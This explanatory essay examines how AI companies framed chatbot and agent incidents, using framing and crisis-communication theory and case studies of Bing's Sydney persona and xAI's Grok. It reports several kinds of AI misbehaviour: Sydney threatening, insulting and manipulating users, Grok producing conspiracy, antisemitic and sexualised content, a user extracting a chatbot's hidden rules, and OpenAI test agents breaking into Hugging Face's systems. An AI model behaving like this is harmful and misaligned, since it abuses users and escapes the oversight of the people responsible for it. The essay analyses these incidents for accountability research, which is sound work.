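# How AI companies have explained chatbot and agent incidents

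## What a company's explanation of an incident does

When a chatbot or an AI agent does harm in public, the company that built it usually gives the first explanation. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps.) Since 2023, AI companies have blamed unusually long conversations, users who tricked or provoked the system, an employee who acted without approval, customers who broke the terms of use, and misconfigured tests. In giving such an explanation, a company names a fault and suggests to the public, often in the same sentence, who should answer for it and what should happen next.

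Suppose a chatbot threatens a user two hours into a conversation. The company might say that the user pushed the chatbot too far, while a critic might say that the company released it too early, and both explanations could be right.

Communication scholars call each of these selective accounts a frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave frames four functions: to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In the provocation story, the problem is an abusive conversation, the user caused it and is to blame, and the remedy is a cap on conversation length or a stricter rule for customers. In the early-release story, the problem is an untested product, the cause is a launch decision, the managers who made it are to blame, and the remedy is more testing or a regulator. A frame need not perform all four functions. A spokesperson who says only that the user "spent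 two hours provoking the system" gives a cause and can leave the judgement to the listener.

Entman gives what an account leaves out as much weight as what it includes. The provocation story may contain no false sentences, but it leaves out the launch date. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, raise this objection to the words used to describe a break-in in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Words like "rogue" blame the software. They argue that an inquiry into the model's behaviour alone can end up helping the company's defence, because it leaves out the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made.

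Wording of this kind can greatly change people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% chose it when they described it as leaving 400 people to die. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it.

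### Two tools for sorting company statements

Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, starts from the accusation. A company's image is in danger only if an audience holds the company responsible for an act and also finds the act offensive, so the company can work on either belief. Benoit sorts the possible replies into five strategies:

- Denial: the company rejects the charge outright or shifts the blame to someone else.
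- Evasion of responsibility: the company admits the act but pleads provocation, accident, good intentions, or a lack of information or control.
- Reducing offensiveness: the company makes the act look less bad, for instance by minimising the damage, praising its own record, attacking the accuser or compensating the victim.
- Corrective action: the company promises to repair the harm or prevent a repeat.
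- Apology, which Benoit calls mortification: the company confesses and asks forgiveness.

"A user pushed it too far" is a plea of provocation if the company accepts that the threat came from its product. It becomes denial by shifting blame if the company claims that the threat really came from the user. "We released it too early" would be at least part of an apology. Real statements mix strategies. Our imaginary company might add that such conversations are a tiny share of all use (minimising), that nobody could have foreseen them (lack of information) and that it has already capped their length (corrective action).

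Companies can evade responsibility even when they apologise. Yang and Chuenterawong (2025), in *Rethinking Crisis Response*, coded 80 corporate apologies, half American and half Korean, using Benoit's categories. The American companies more often evaded responsibility or played down the offence, while the Korean ones offered more corrective action. Neither group used denial, but that finding means little because the researchers searched for "corporate apology" and kept only texts with words such as "sorry" or "regret".

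Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory matches response strategies to kinds of crisis, which Benoit's list does not do. Under the theory, an organisation should concede more the more responsible the public considers it. Coombs distinguishes crises in which the organisation looks like a victim (product tampering, a false rumour), accidents such as a technical failure, and crises that people regard as deliberate or preventable. As responsibility increases, the recommended response moves from denial, to excuses and minimising, to compensation and full apology. A history of similar crises leads the public to consider an organisation more responsible, so after a third similar accident, a company may have to respond as if to misconduct.

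Under this scheme, a threat from a provoked chatbot resembles product tampering, while a threat from a chatbot released too early resembles management misconduct. A company that convinces the public the chatbot was provoked therefore owes much less. But Coombs reports in *State of Crisis Communication* that denial deepens the damage if the organisation later turns out to bear even a little responsibility, and he advises against it whenever responsibility is unclear. Responsibility is rarely clear in the first days after a chatbot fails. Coombs also notes that legal concerns make managers hesitate to apologise, and Benoit concedes that a firm may have to choose between restoring its image and avoiding litigation.

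Both men wrote for people who manage reputations. Their categories describe how a company responded, and the response may be honest. When customers died from poisoned Tylenol capsules, the company shifted the blame to an unknown poisoner, and Benoit treats the company as innocent. He is more critical of Exxon, which blamed the captain of the *Exxon Valdez* for its 1989 oil spill. Benoit argues that Exxon at best shared the blame with the captain, because it had hired him and put him in charge of the ship. Critics can make the same argument whenever an AI company blames a single employee.

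### The parts of a chatbot that companies point to

A company trains a chatbot's model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers. It first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and then to favour the kinds of reply the company wants. Most of this training happens before any customer uses the chatbot. When a customer sends a message, the software assembles one long text. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the chatbot, followed by the conversation history (the earlier messages from both sides) and the new message. The model then writes the reply by continuing this text piece by piece.

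Companies can train a model to refuse some requests, forbid topics in the system prompt, and use separate filters to check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce what these safeguards should block.

This arrangement gives the usual explanations some technical basis. In a two-hour conversation, the history can be much longer than the system prompt, and it includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so one odd reply can lead to more. The claim that a system failed because the session ran long is therefore plausible, but it is incomplete because the company decided how long a session could run and how much history to keep. Of the parts in the table below, only the user's input comes entirely from outside the company.

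| Part | What a company might say about it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model picked up bad patterns from its data | Very little for a closed model; the weights, though seldom the data, for an open one |
| System prompt | Somebody changed the instructions | The text, if the company publishes it, but not proof that this text was in use on the day |
| Safeguards | A filter missed this case | How the product responds to tests now, but not its earlier settings or alerts |
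| Conversation history | The session ran too long | The user's copy or screenshots; the company holds the full log |
| User input | The user tricked the system | The same transcript, if the user or a court releases it |

Even a complete transcript may not be enough to reproduce a failure. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same message can get a different reply. Companies also often change the product within days of an embarrassing incident, so someone testing it a week later may be testing a different system.

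Companies sometimes give chosen outsiders far more access than the public gets. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations as assessors of its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold material from one assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The assignments that ITPro describes cover the behaviour of models and the strength of safeguards, and do not include checking OpenAI's past explanations to the public.

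### Where explanations appear

An executive's post on social media is often the quickest account of an incident, and it reaches users, investors and reporters at the same time. A company has good reason to hurry. Coombs finds, across many experiments, that an organisation suffers less damage when it discloses a crisis before anyone else does, which he calls "stealing thunder", a phrase borrowed from lawyers. But an executive who posts quickly may be explaining a failure that the engineers have not yet diagnosed.

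A post on the company's blog comes later, and more people have usually worked on it. It typically gives a cause and describes corrective action to persuade customers that the product is safe to use. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the few proactive official responses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures. One came from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay had begun posting racist messages within a day of its launch. The paper found that the companies that responded promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

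A spokesperson answers a reporter's question, often in a sentence or two, to get the company's side into the reporter's story. Richards and her co-authors found that such quotations often blamed the user or a third party. When a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it to their practice. Entman thought journalists were poorly equipped to deal with this kind of framing, since they may report scattered opposing facts without challenging the dominant frame.

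Lawyers write court filings to win the case. In an American civil case, the defendant's answer admits or denies each of the plaintiff's allegations. It may also add affirmative defences, which are reasons the defendant should not be liable even if the plaintiff's facts are proved. Lawyers have reason to include every defence that might succeed, and they may plead defences that are hard to reconcile with each other. A filing is therefore a good guide to the responsibility a company is prepared to contest, but it doesn't reliably show which explanation the company finds most convincing.

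A technical report is written for engineers, regulators and security specialists. It is the most informative of these documents because it may give a timeline and a chain of causes in enough detail for another expert to find a mistake, although the company still decides where the timeline begins.

Benoit expected organisations to address different audiences differently, but he thought contradictory messages were risky. When a company tells users that it must do better but tells a judge that the user was at fault, the difference is worth studying.

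### First accounts as evidence

A company's first account of an incident matters partly because the company gives it before any inquiry, without knowing what a court or an outside investigator will find. The account can then be compared with the findings. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, outside researchers investigated with OpenAI's consent. They found that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, going back to late May (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

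*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from before December 2024 in a public repository and found investigations of any kind in 357, about a third. That count includes press investigations and companies' reviews of themselves. Government bodies investigated 220. The fractions are rough because a language model did much of the coding and the repository relies on public sources, which can miss private inquiries. Still, for most of these incidents, the company's own account may be the fullest explanation anyone will get. In aviation, by contrast, specialist investigators publish detailed findings on accidents. Richards and her co-authors note that the AI Incident Database has no such reports for most of its entries.

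New reporting laws have not closed the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. According to Mother Jones, the voluntary inquiry had only three researchers, who spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

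In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal investigation board. The bill responds to what SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes as the companies' control over the investigation of their own breaches. The board would have subpoena powers and publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. But it would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, so it would probably not cover a case in which a chatbot harmed a teenager in conversation.

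A company's first account of an incident shows only what it chose to tell a particular audience on a particular day. Its writers may have been sincere but mistaken, or they may have picked the most convenient of several true causes. If five companies all blame long conversations, the reason may be a weakness common to their products, or their lawyers may agree on what is safe to admit. Internal messages would be better evidence of what a company believed, but outsiders seldom see them unless a lawsuit forces their release. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over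 time.

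## Microsoft on Bing's Sydney persona, 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot that ran on a language model from OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT about ten weeks earlier. Microsoft opened a limited preview with a waiting list, planned to expand it to millions of people within weeks, and said it wanted feedback from real use to improve its models (Microsoft, 2023). At first it set no limit on conversation length, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

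Within a week, testers were posting screenshots of hostile replies. One tester had asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot gave the release date as 16 December 2022 and said this was in the future because it was 12 February 2023. When the user repeated that the year was 2023, the chatbot called the user "unreasonable and stubborn", according to EM360Tech. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had published the chatbot's internal rules on Twitter. *AI #1*, by thezvi, quotes the chatbot as telling him, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

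The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, *New York Times* columnist Roose (2023) described two hours of chat, and he published the transcript, which contains 61 messages from him. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people repress, and asked the chatbot to describe its own without holding back. Its 16th reply listed wishes, including to be free and to be alive. In its 44th, it said its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It later told him that he was not happily married.

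Microsoft had used Sydney as a code name during development, and users adopted it for the moody, insistent persona that appeared in these conversations. Microsoft published its first explanation on 15 February, the day before Roose's column came out. On 17 February it limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply.

### The first-week post

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* is mainly a progress report. It first reports that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It discusses the hostile replies about halfway through, in a passage about chat. Microsoft wrote that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of line with "our designed tone".

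Microsoft believed the behavior had two causes. In a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also sometimes copied the tone in which a user asked it to respond. Microsoft said this second problem took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it. The company was considering finer controls over style and a tool for clearing the conversation.

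Losing track of the question could explain why a chatbot repeats itself or gives advice on a topic the user has left behind, but not why it would insult the user. Copying the user's tone could explain an insult, since a language model continues the text it is given, and angry messages tend to be followed by more anger. But two or three angry messages might be enough for that. Only losing track of the question clearly depends on the length of the conversation, and it is the weaker explanation of the replies that had alarmed people.

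The 71% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it measures approval of Bing's answers to searches and Microsoft gave no separate figure for chat. In Benoit's terms, citing it is an appeal to the company's good record. Microsoft also pleaded provocation, claimed that the problem was rare, and pleaded limited foresight, saying it had not fully envisioned people using chat for "social entertainment". Microsoft did not apologize in the post, but thanked people for testing the limits of the service in two-hour sessions.

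Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called Microsoft's framing of the problem as one of tone "disingenuous" because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. The Associated Press quoted him in *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, published by NBC DFW, and reported that the chatbot had claimed to have evidence linking one of the agency's reporters to a murder in the 1990s.

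Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, expressed less certainty about the cause than the company did in its later posts. In an interview with Roose on the day of the first-week post, he said that the conversation's length and wide range might have contributed, but that he did not know why the chatbot had described dark desires or declared its love. He added that the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it generally moves from reality.

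Over the next six days, Microsoft simplified its explanation. When it announced the cap, it said only that very long sessions could confuse the model, and did not mention tone or provocation. By 21 February, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, had written that long sessions confuse the model, "which leads to" answers that are less accurate or in an unintended tone (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Six days earlier, Microsoft had described the model's habit of copying the user as a separate cause of the tone problem. Microsoft may have learned something in between, but it published no evidence for the change.

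Some reporters repeated the long-session explanation as fact. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) said in its full headline that this was because the chatbot "gets emotional if it works for too long". Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* said under its headline that the chatbot could get confused in long sessions or when people used it for entertainment.

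### How many conversations were long

Microsoft supported its account with figures about session length. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, which announced the cap, reported that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Fifty messages is a much higher threshold than the 15 questions Microsoft had named two days before. Even if the company counted messages from both sides, a 50-message conversation contains about 25 questions. At least 1% of conversations must therefore have reached 15 questions, and the share was probably higher, but Microsoft did not publish it. Microsoft also did not say how often hostile replies occurred in conversations of different lengths. It could have estimated this from its logs, and the figures would have tested its explanation directly.

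Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers (*Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things*, GBH, 2023). If each tester had held one conversation, the 1% that were long would number 10,000, though most of those were presumably harmless. But Mehdi could only count the cases Microsoft knew about, and the public ones came from people who chose to post screenshots or write articles.

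A month after launch, Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* an average of roughly three "chats" per session and a total of more than 45 million. He seems to have used "chats" to mean turns, as he did when he announced new limits. The low average fits the claim that long sessions were unusual, but it is weak evidence of how people would have used the chatbot without restrictions, because Microsoft had capped sessions for most of that month.

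### Hostility in short conversations

If long sessions were the main cause, hostile replies should have been rare in short ones. The *Avatar* exchange fits this explanation poorly, because everything in the published accounts of it, from the question about cinemas to the corrections of the year and the insults, would fit into a handful of turns. The user was also looking for a film, which is an ordinary use of a search engine. Microsoft admitted in its first-week post that Bing struggled with questions that needed very recent data, which might explain the wrong date but not why the chatbot became hostile to a user who corrected it.

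The screenshots are imperfect evidence because they may leave out earlier turns. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* treated the exchange as alleged.

Von Hagen seems to have needed even less prompting. According to a news report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 477*, the chatbot gave him its menacing answer after he asked whether it knew anything about him. Microsoft could reply that he was not an ordinary user, since he had already published the chatbot's rules, but his case suggests a cause that Microsoft had not listed. Bing could search the web and feed the results to the model, so a question about von Hagen could bring up his own posts about Bing. The AP reporter's trouble also began with news coverage of Bing's mistakes. The AP found that the chatbot became defensive "after just a handful of questions" on that subject. Its worst insults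 came later, in a long conversation, but the topic may have mattered as much as the length.

ChatGPT used OpenAI technology closely related to Bing's, but the AP described it as far less likely to produce insults because it usually declined or dodged provocative questions. Narayanan concluded that Microsoft had removed OpenAI's guardrails, which he called "utterly bizarre". The AP story contains no inside evidence of this. Still, if a similar model could hold conversations without abusing people, something about Microsoft's version, such as its training, system prompt or filters, probably contributed to Bing's insults.

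Some evidence also supports Microsoft's side. A passage on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2023) compares a long chat with Bing to a hall of mirrors, in which a testy user gets a testy bot and a user who asks weird questions gets weird answers. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) argues that the chatbot behaved with Roose much as machine-learning engineers would expect. Roose conceded that he had deliberately pushed it out of its comfort zone.

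Roose's transcript fits Microsoft's account in places. The chatbot listed its wishes after he asked for its unfiltered shadow self, and it declared its love just after he told it that he trusted and liked it and asked for a secret. Mirroring his tone is a weaker explanation for what followed. Roose asked five times to change the subject or mode, but the chatbot still ended the night by writing that it wanted to love him and be loved. By then its own declarations filled much of the conversation history, and a model that continues its own earlier text could get stuck in this way. This was a long-session failure, and OpenAI later acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT.

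The transcript also shows that Microsoft's safety filter three times cut off or deleted a reply about destructive acts and replaced it with a stock refusal, but did not block the declarations of love. The replies that reached Roose therefore depended partly on what Microsoft had designed the filter to block.

### Complaints before the launch

A user named Deepa Gupta had described much the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. Gupta, who was trying a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney in India, wrote that it became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they closely resembled those from February. According to Willison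 (2023), Microsoft later took the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

Another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

These posts contradicted Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services. On 19 February he tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints in its analysis. His first claim may well have been sincere, since a company can miss complaints posted on its own website, particularly if the staff there have never heard of the product.

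Microsoft's spokesperson described Sydney as an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. This is a mild version of the old-version explanation, the claim that a failure belongs to a model since replaced. It is a weak defense here, because if an earlier version failed in the same way as the one Microsoft launched, the fault had survived an upgrade. The spokesperson also said that lessons from the Indian trial had informed the new Bing. Ribas described some of those lessons to the AP, saying that as late as November the model was still making up wrong answers and was not good enough for search. Microsoft had been looking for inaccuracy and found it, but the AP could not establish how much the company knew about the aggression.

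The Indian exchange does support one part of the first-week post. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta also became increasingly aggressive and swore at the chatbot. The chatbot may therefore have been mirroring his tone in November, in which case Microsoft had an example of its second cause months before it gave that cause publicly.

### What the turn cap fixed

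Microsoft began to loosen the cap within four days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |

The cap prevented sessions as long as Roose's. His would have ended after his fifth message, in which he asked to see the chatbot's rules. Once a session reached the limit, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input.

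This is only limited evidence about the cause. A five-turn limit would have prevented Roose's conversation whether the trouble came from confusion, mirroring, deliberate provocation or the chatbot's own earlier replies, because all of these had many turns in which to build up. Microsoft could not rely on the limit to prevent an outburst like the one von Hagen received. If trouble started at 15 questions, a limit of ten or twelve would have been enough, so Microsoft may have chosen five out of caution or because it knew of failures in shorter sessions.

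Microsoft made other changes at the same time as it shortened chat sessions. GeekWire quotes a company statement that it was adjusting the chatbot's responses to make them "coherent, relevant and positive". When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now said it preferred not to continue the conversation. Anyone who found the chatbot calmer in late February could not tell whether the shorter sessions or the new refusals were responsible.

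Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that by 25 March Microsoft had raised the limit to 20 turns per conversation, which was past the length at which it had said the problem occurred. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* quotes a message in which Mehdi attributed the earlier increase to ten turns to "steady progress with quality of experience". He did not say what the engineers had changed. But if they had made 20-turn conversations safe enough to allow, then conversation length was one of the conditions that led the February model to fail, and there was something in the product to fix.

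### The race with Google

Critics at the time had the simpler explanation that Microsoft released the chatbot too early because it wanted to beat Google. The AP described Microsoft as racing to get the technology to consumers before Google did. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the industry, was astonished that Microsoft could have had warning of the problem in November and still gone ahead, forcing Google to give up its own caution. Narayanan told NPR that companies face a trade-off, because one that tries to anticipate every kind of conversation may lose to a faster competitor. But he still thought it "very clear" that this was not a responsible way to release the chatbot.

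A commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of Sydney's replies on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a press report that Microsoft's partner OpenAI warned the company early in 2023 against rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more. The quoted passage cites unnamed people and does not make clear whether the warning came before the launch. Matsakis, however, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wrote that the company's researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways of measuring them.

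Microsoft said that it could find such faults only by testing in public. Scott told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi said that the company did not regret the release. On 21 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions, and that finding unusual uses was "the very reason" for the preview. In May, Microsoft (2023) still called real-world testing critical to its success.

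This argument was consistent with Microsoft's launch announcement, which had already asked for feedback from real use. It also has some merit, since a company's own testers may never have a long conversation about Jung with a search engine. But Microsoft had already tried Sydney on outside users in India, and at least one of them had reported the fault. In November, no one at the company read the report and passed it on. Microsoft also did not need a public test to learn that a conversation with no limit could run for hours. It had a limit in place two days after its first-week post, so it could presumably have launched with one and raised it as testers found problems.

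Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that became personal, but had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of scenarios where things went wrong. Both statements can be true, but together they mean that almost no result of the preview would have counted against the decision to hold it.

### Tay, seven years earlier

Microsoft had faced a similar embarrassment in 2016, when its chatbot Tay posted racist and sexist tweets. The company said at first that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and that it was making adjustments. Peter Lee, a senior executive in its research division, later made a fuller statement. According to PCWorld, he blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but he also admitted that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". PCWorld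 noted that he did not describe how the attack worked. Many observers thought that users had told Tay to repeat phrases, some of which it then learned.

Lee blamed users far more directly in 2016 than Microsoft did in 2023, but he also conceded far more. He called Tay's tweets "reprehensible", said users had caused them and admitted that his company should have been ready. In February 2023, Microsoft described responses outside its "designed tone", thanked the testers who had provoked them and did not take responsibility for any specific failure. The circumstances differed, because Tay's messages were public and racist, while Bing's were mostly private until testers invited by Microsoft shared them.

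Lee apologised only for a failure of foresight, not for launching Tay. But his apology made it harder for Microsoft to use the same excuse again, which fits Coombs's point about organisations with a history of similar crises. In February 2023, Scott said on a *New York Times* podcast that after Tay the company "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts in India, but argued that they should have known chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them.

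## xAI on Grok's political and sexual outputs, 2025–2026

Microsoft blamed Sydney's outbursts on long conversations and the users who had them. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong in February and May 2025, xAI blamed an unapproved change by someone it did not name. For two later failures, xAI and Musk gave other causes, including faulty code and users who attacked the system.

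xAI acquired X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Grok has an app and an account on X, where any user can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Outsiders could therefore watch many of Grok's failures as they happened, whereas Bing's had mostly reached the public through testers' screenshots.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore critics

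xAI released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, in mid-February 2025. Within days, users found a line in its system prompt that told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction did not fully work. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, while a setting that displayed its reasoning revealed the instruction.

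Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, was answering users on X by Sunday 23 February, before much of the press had covered the story. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee who thought the change would help had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk "was not involved at any point".

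Babuschkin said xAI undid the change as soon as people pointed it out, and he offered no other remedy. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote, and said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. Users had caught the change because they could read the prompt. But Babuschkin had also disclosed that an employee could alter what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, and he did not promise to change that.

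Mentioning OpenAI was a strange choice. It moved some of the blame onto a rival whose executives Musk had been feuding with for years, but an employee's previous job does not explain how an unreviewed edit reached a live product.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May, Grok told X users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what they had asked. Their questions were about such things as how many times HBO had changed its name, a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog. Grok often began on topic, then turned to murdered farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted.

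xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, Platformer reported, before posting a statement late on Thursday. It dated the failure to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its reply bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change broke the company's policies and "core values", xAI wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a further admission: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." Code review is the ordinary practice of having a second engineer approve a change before it goes live.

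This time xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and VentureBeat quotes its promise that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and handle incidents that automated systems missed.

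The technical part of this account is credible. Two computer scientists had already told the news site 404 Media that a prompt edit was the likely cause, because that is how someone would change a chatbot's output quickly, without regard for side effects. Such an edit affects every conversation at once, which is consistent with Grok bringing up South Africa in reply to a question about HBO.

Grok's own explanations are worthless as evidence, because a language model has no record of who edited its instructions and can at best repeat what its prompt contains. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address "white genocide", AFP reported. When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the theory, Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

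xAI's statement explains a related failure less well. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described this as a possible side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives". xAI also linked the Holocaust reply to the unauthorised change. But the South Africa replies had stopped the day before. If they stopped because xAI had removed the edit, the edit cannot easily explain what Grok wrote on the 15th.

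### July 2025: antisemitic replies

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts and, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), removed a directive from Grok's instructions the same day.

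In the first explanation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which placed at least part of the responsibility on users. xAI posted a longer account on 12 July, four days after the replies. It apologised "deeply" for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that the update had changed Grok's behaviour by "unexpectedly incorporating a set of deprecated instructions". xAI placed the fault in an "upstream code path", meaning that software had put the retired instructions back into Grok's prompt before the model received it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of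 posts on X, even extremist ones.

xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt. Of its four explanations this was the most useful to outsiders. It gave a start time, a duration of 16 hours and a mechanism, and it contained a real apology.

xAI also insisted that the fault lay in the prompt and was independent of the underlying language model. Musk contradicted this on the same day. Maginative reproduces a post in which he said that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the trained model beneath the chatbot, the very part that xAI had just cleared.

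They may each have been partly right. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because companies first train these models on unfiltered online text. He thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. On this view, Grok picked up antisemitism in training and the instructions led it to express it. xAI's statement would then be accurate about the trigger but omit the source of the antisemitism.

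### Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

Shortly before Christmas 2025, xAI gave Grok a button that let users edit any image on X. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, based on an AFP dispatch, traces the complaints to this feature. From late December, users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress real women and children in photographs or pose them sexually, and Grok published the results. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out that some of the images were of minors, in apparent violation of Grok's own acceptable use policy.

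The earliest admission came from the Grok account, which replied to a user on 2 January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* attributed these words to "the people behind Grok". But the account posts the chatbot's output, so perhaps nobody at xAI wrote the reply or checked whether fixes were under way.

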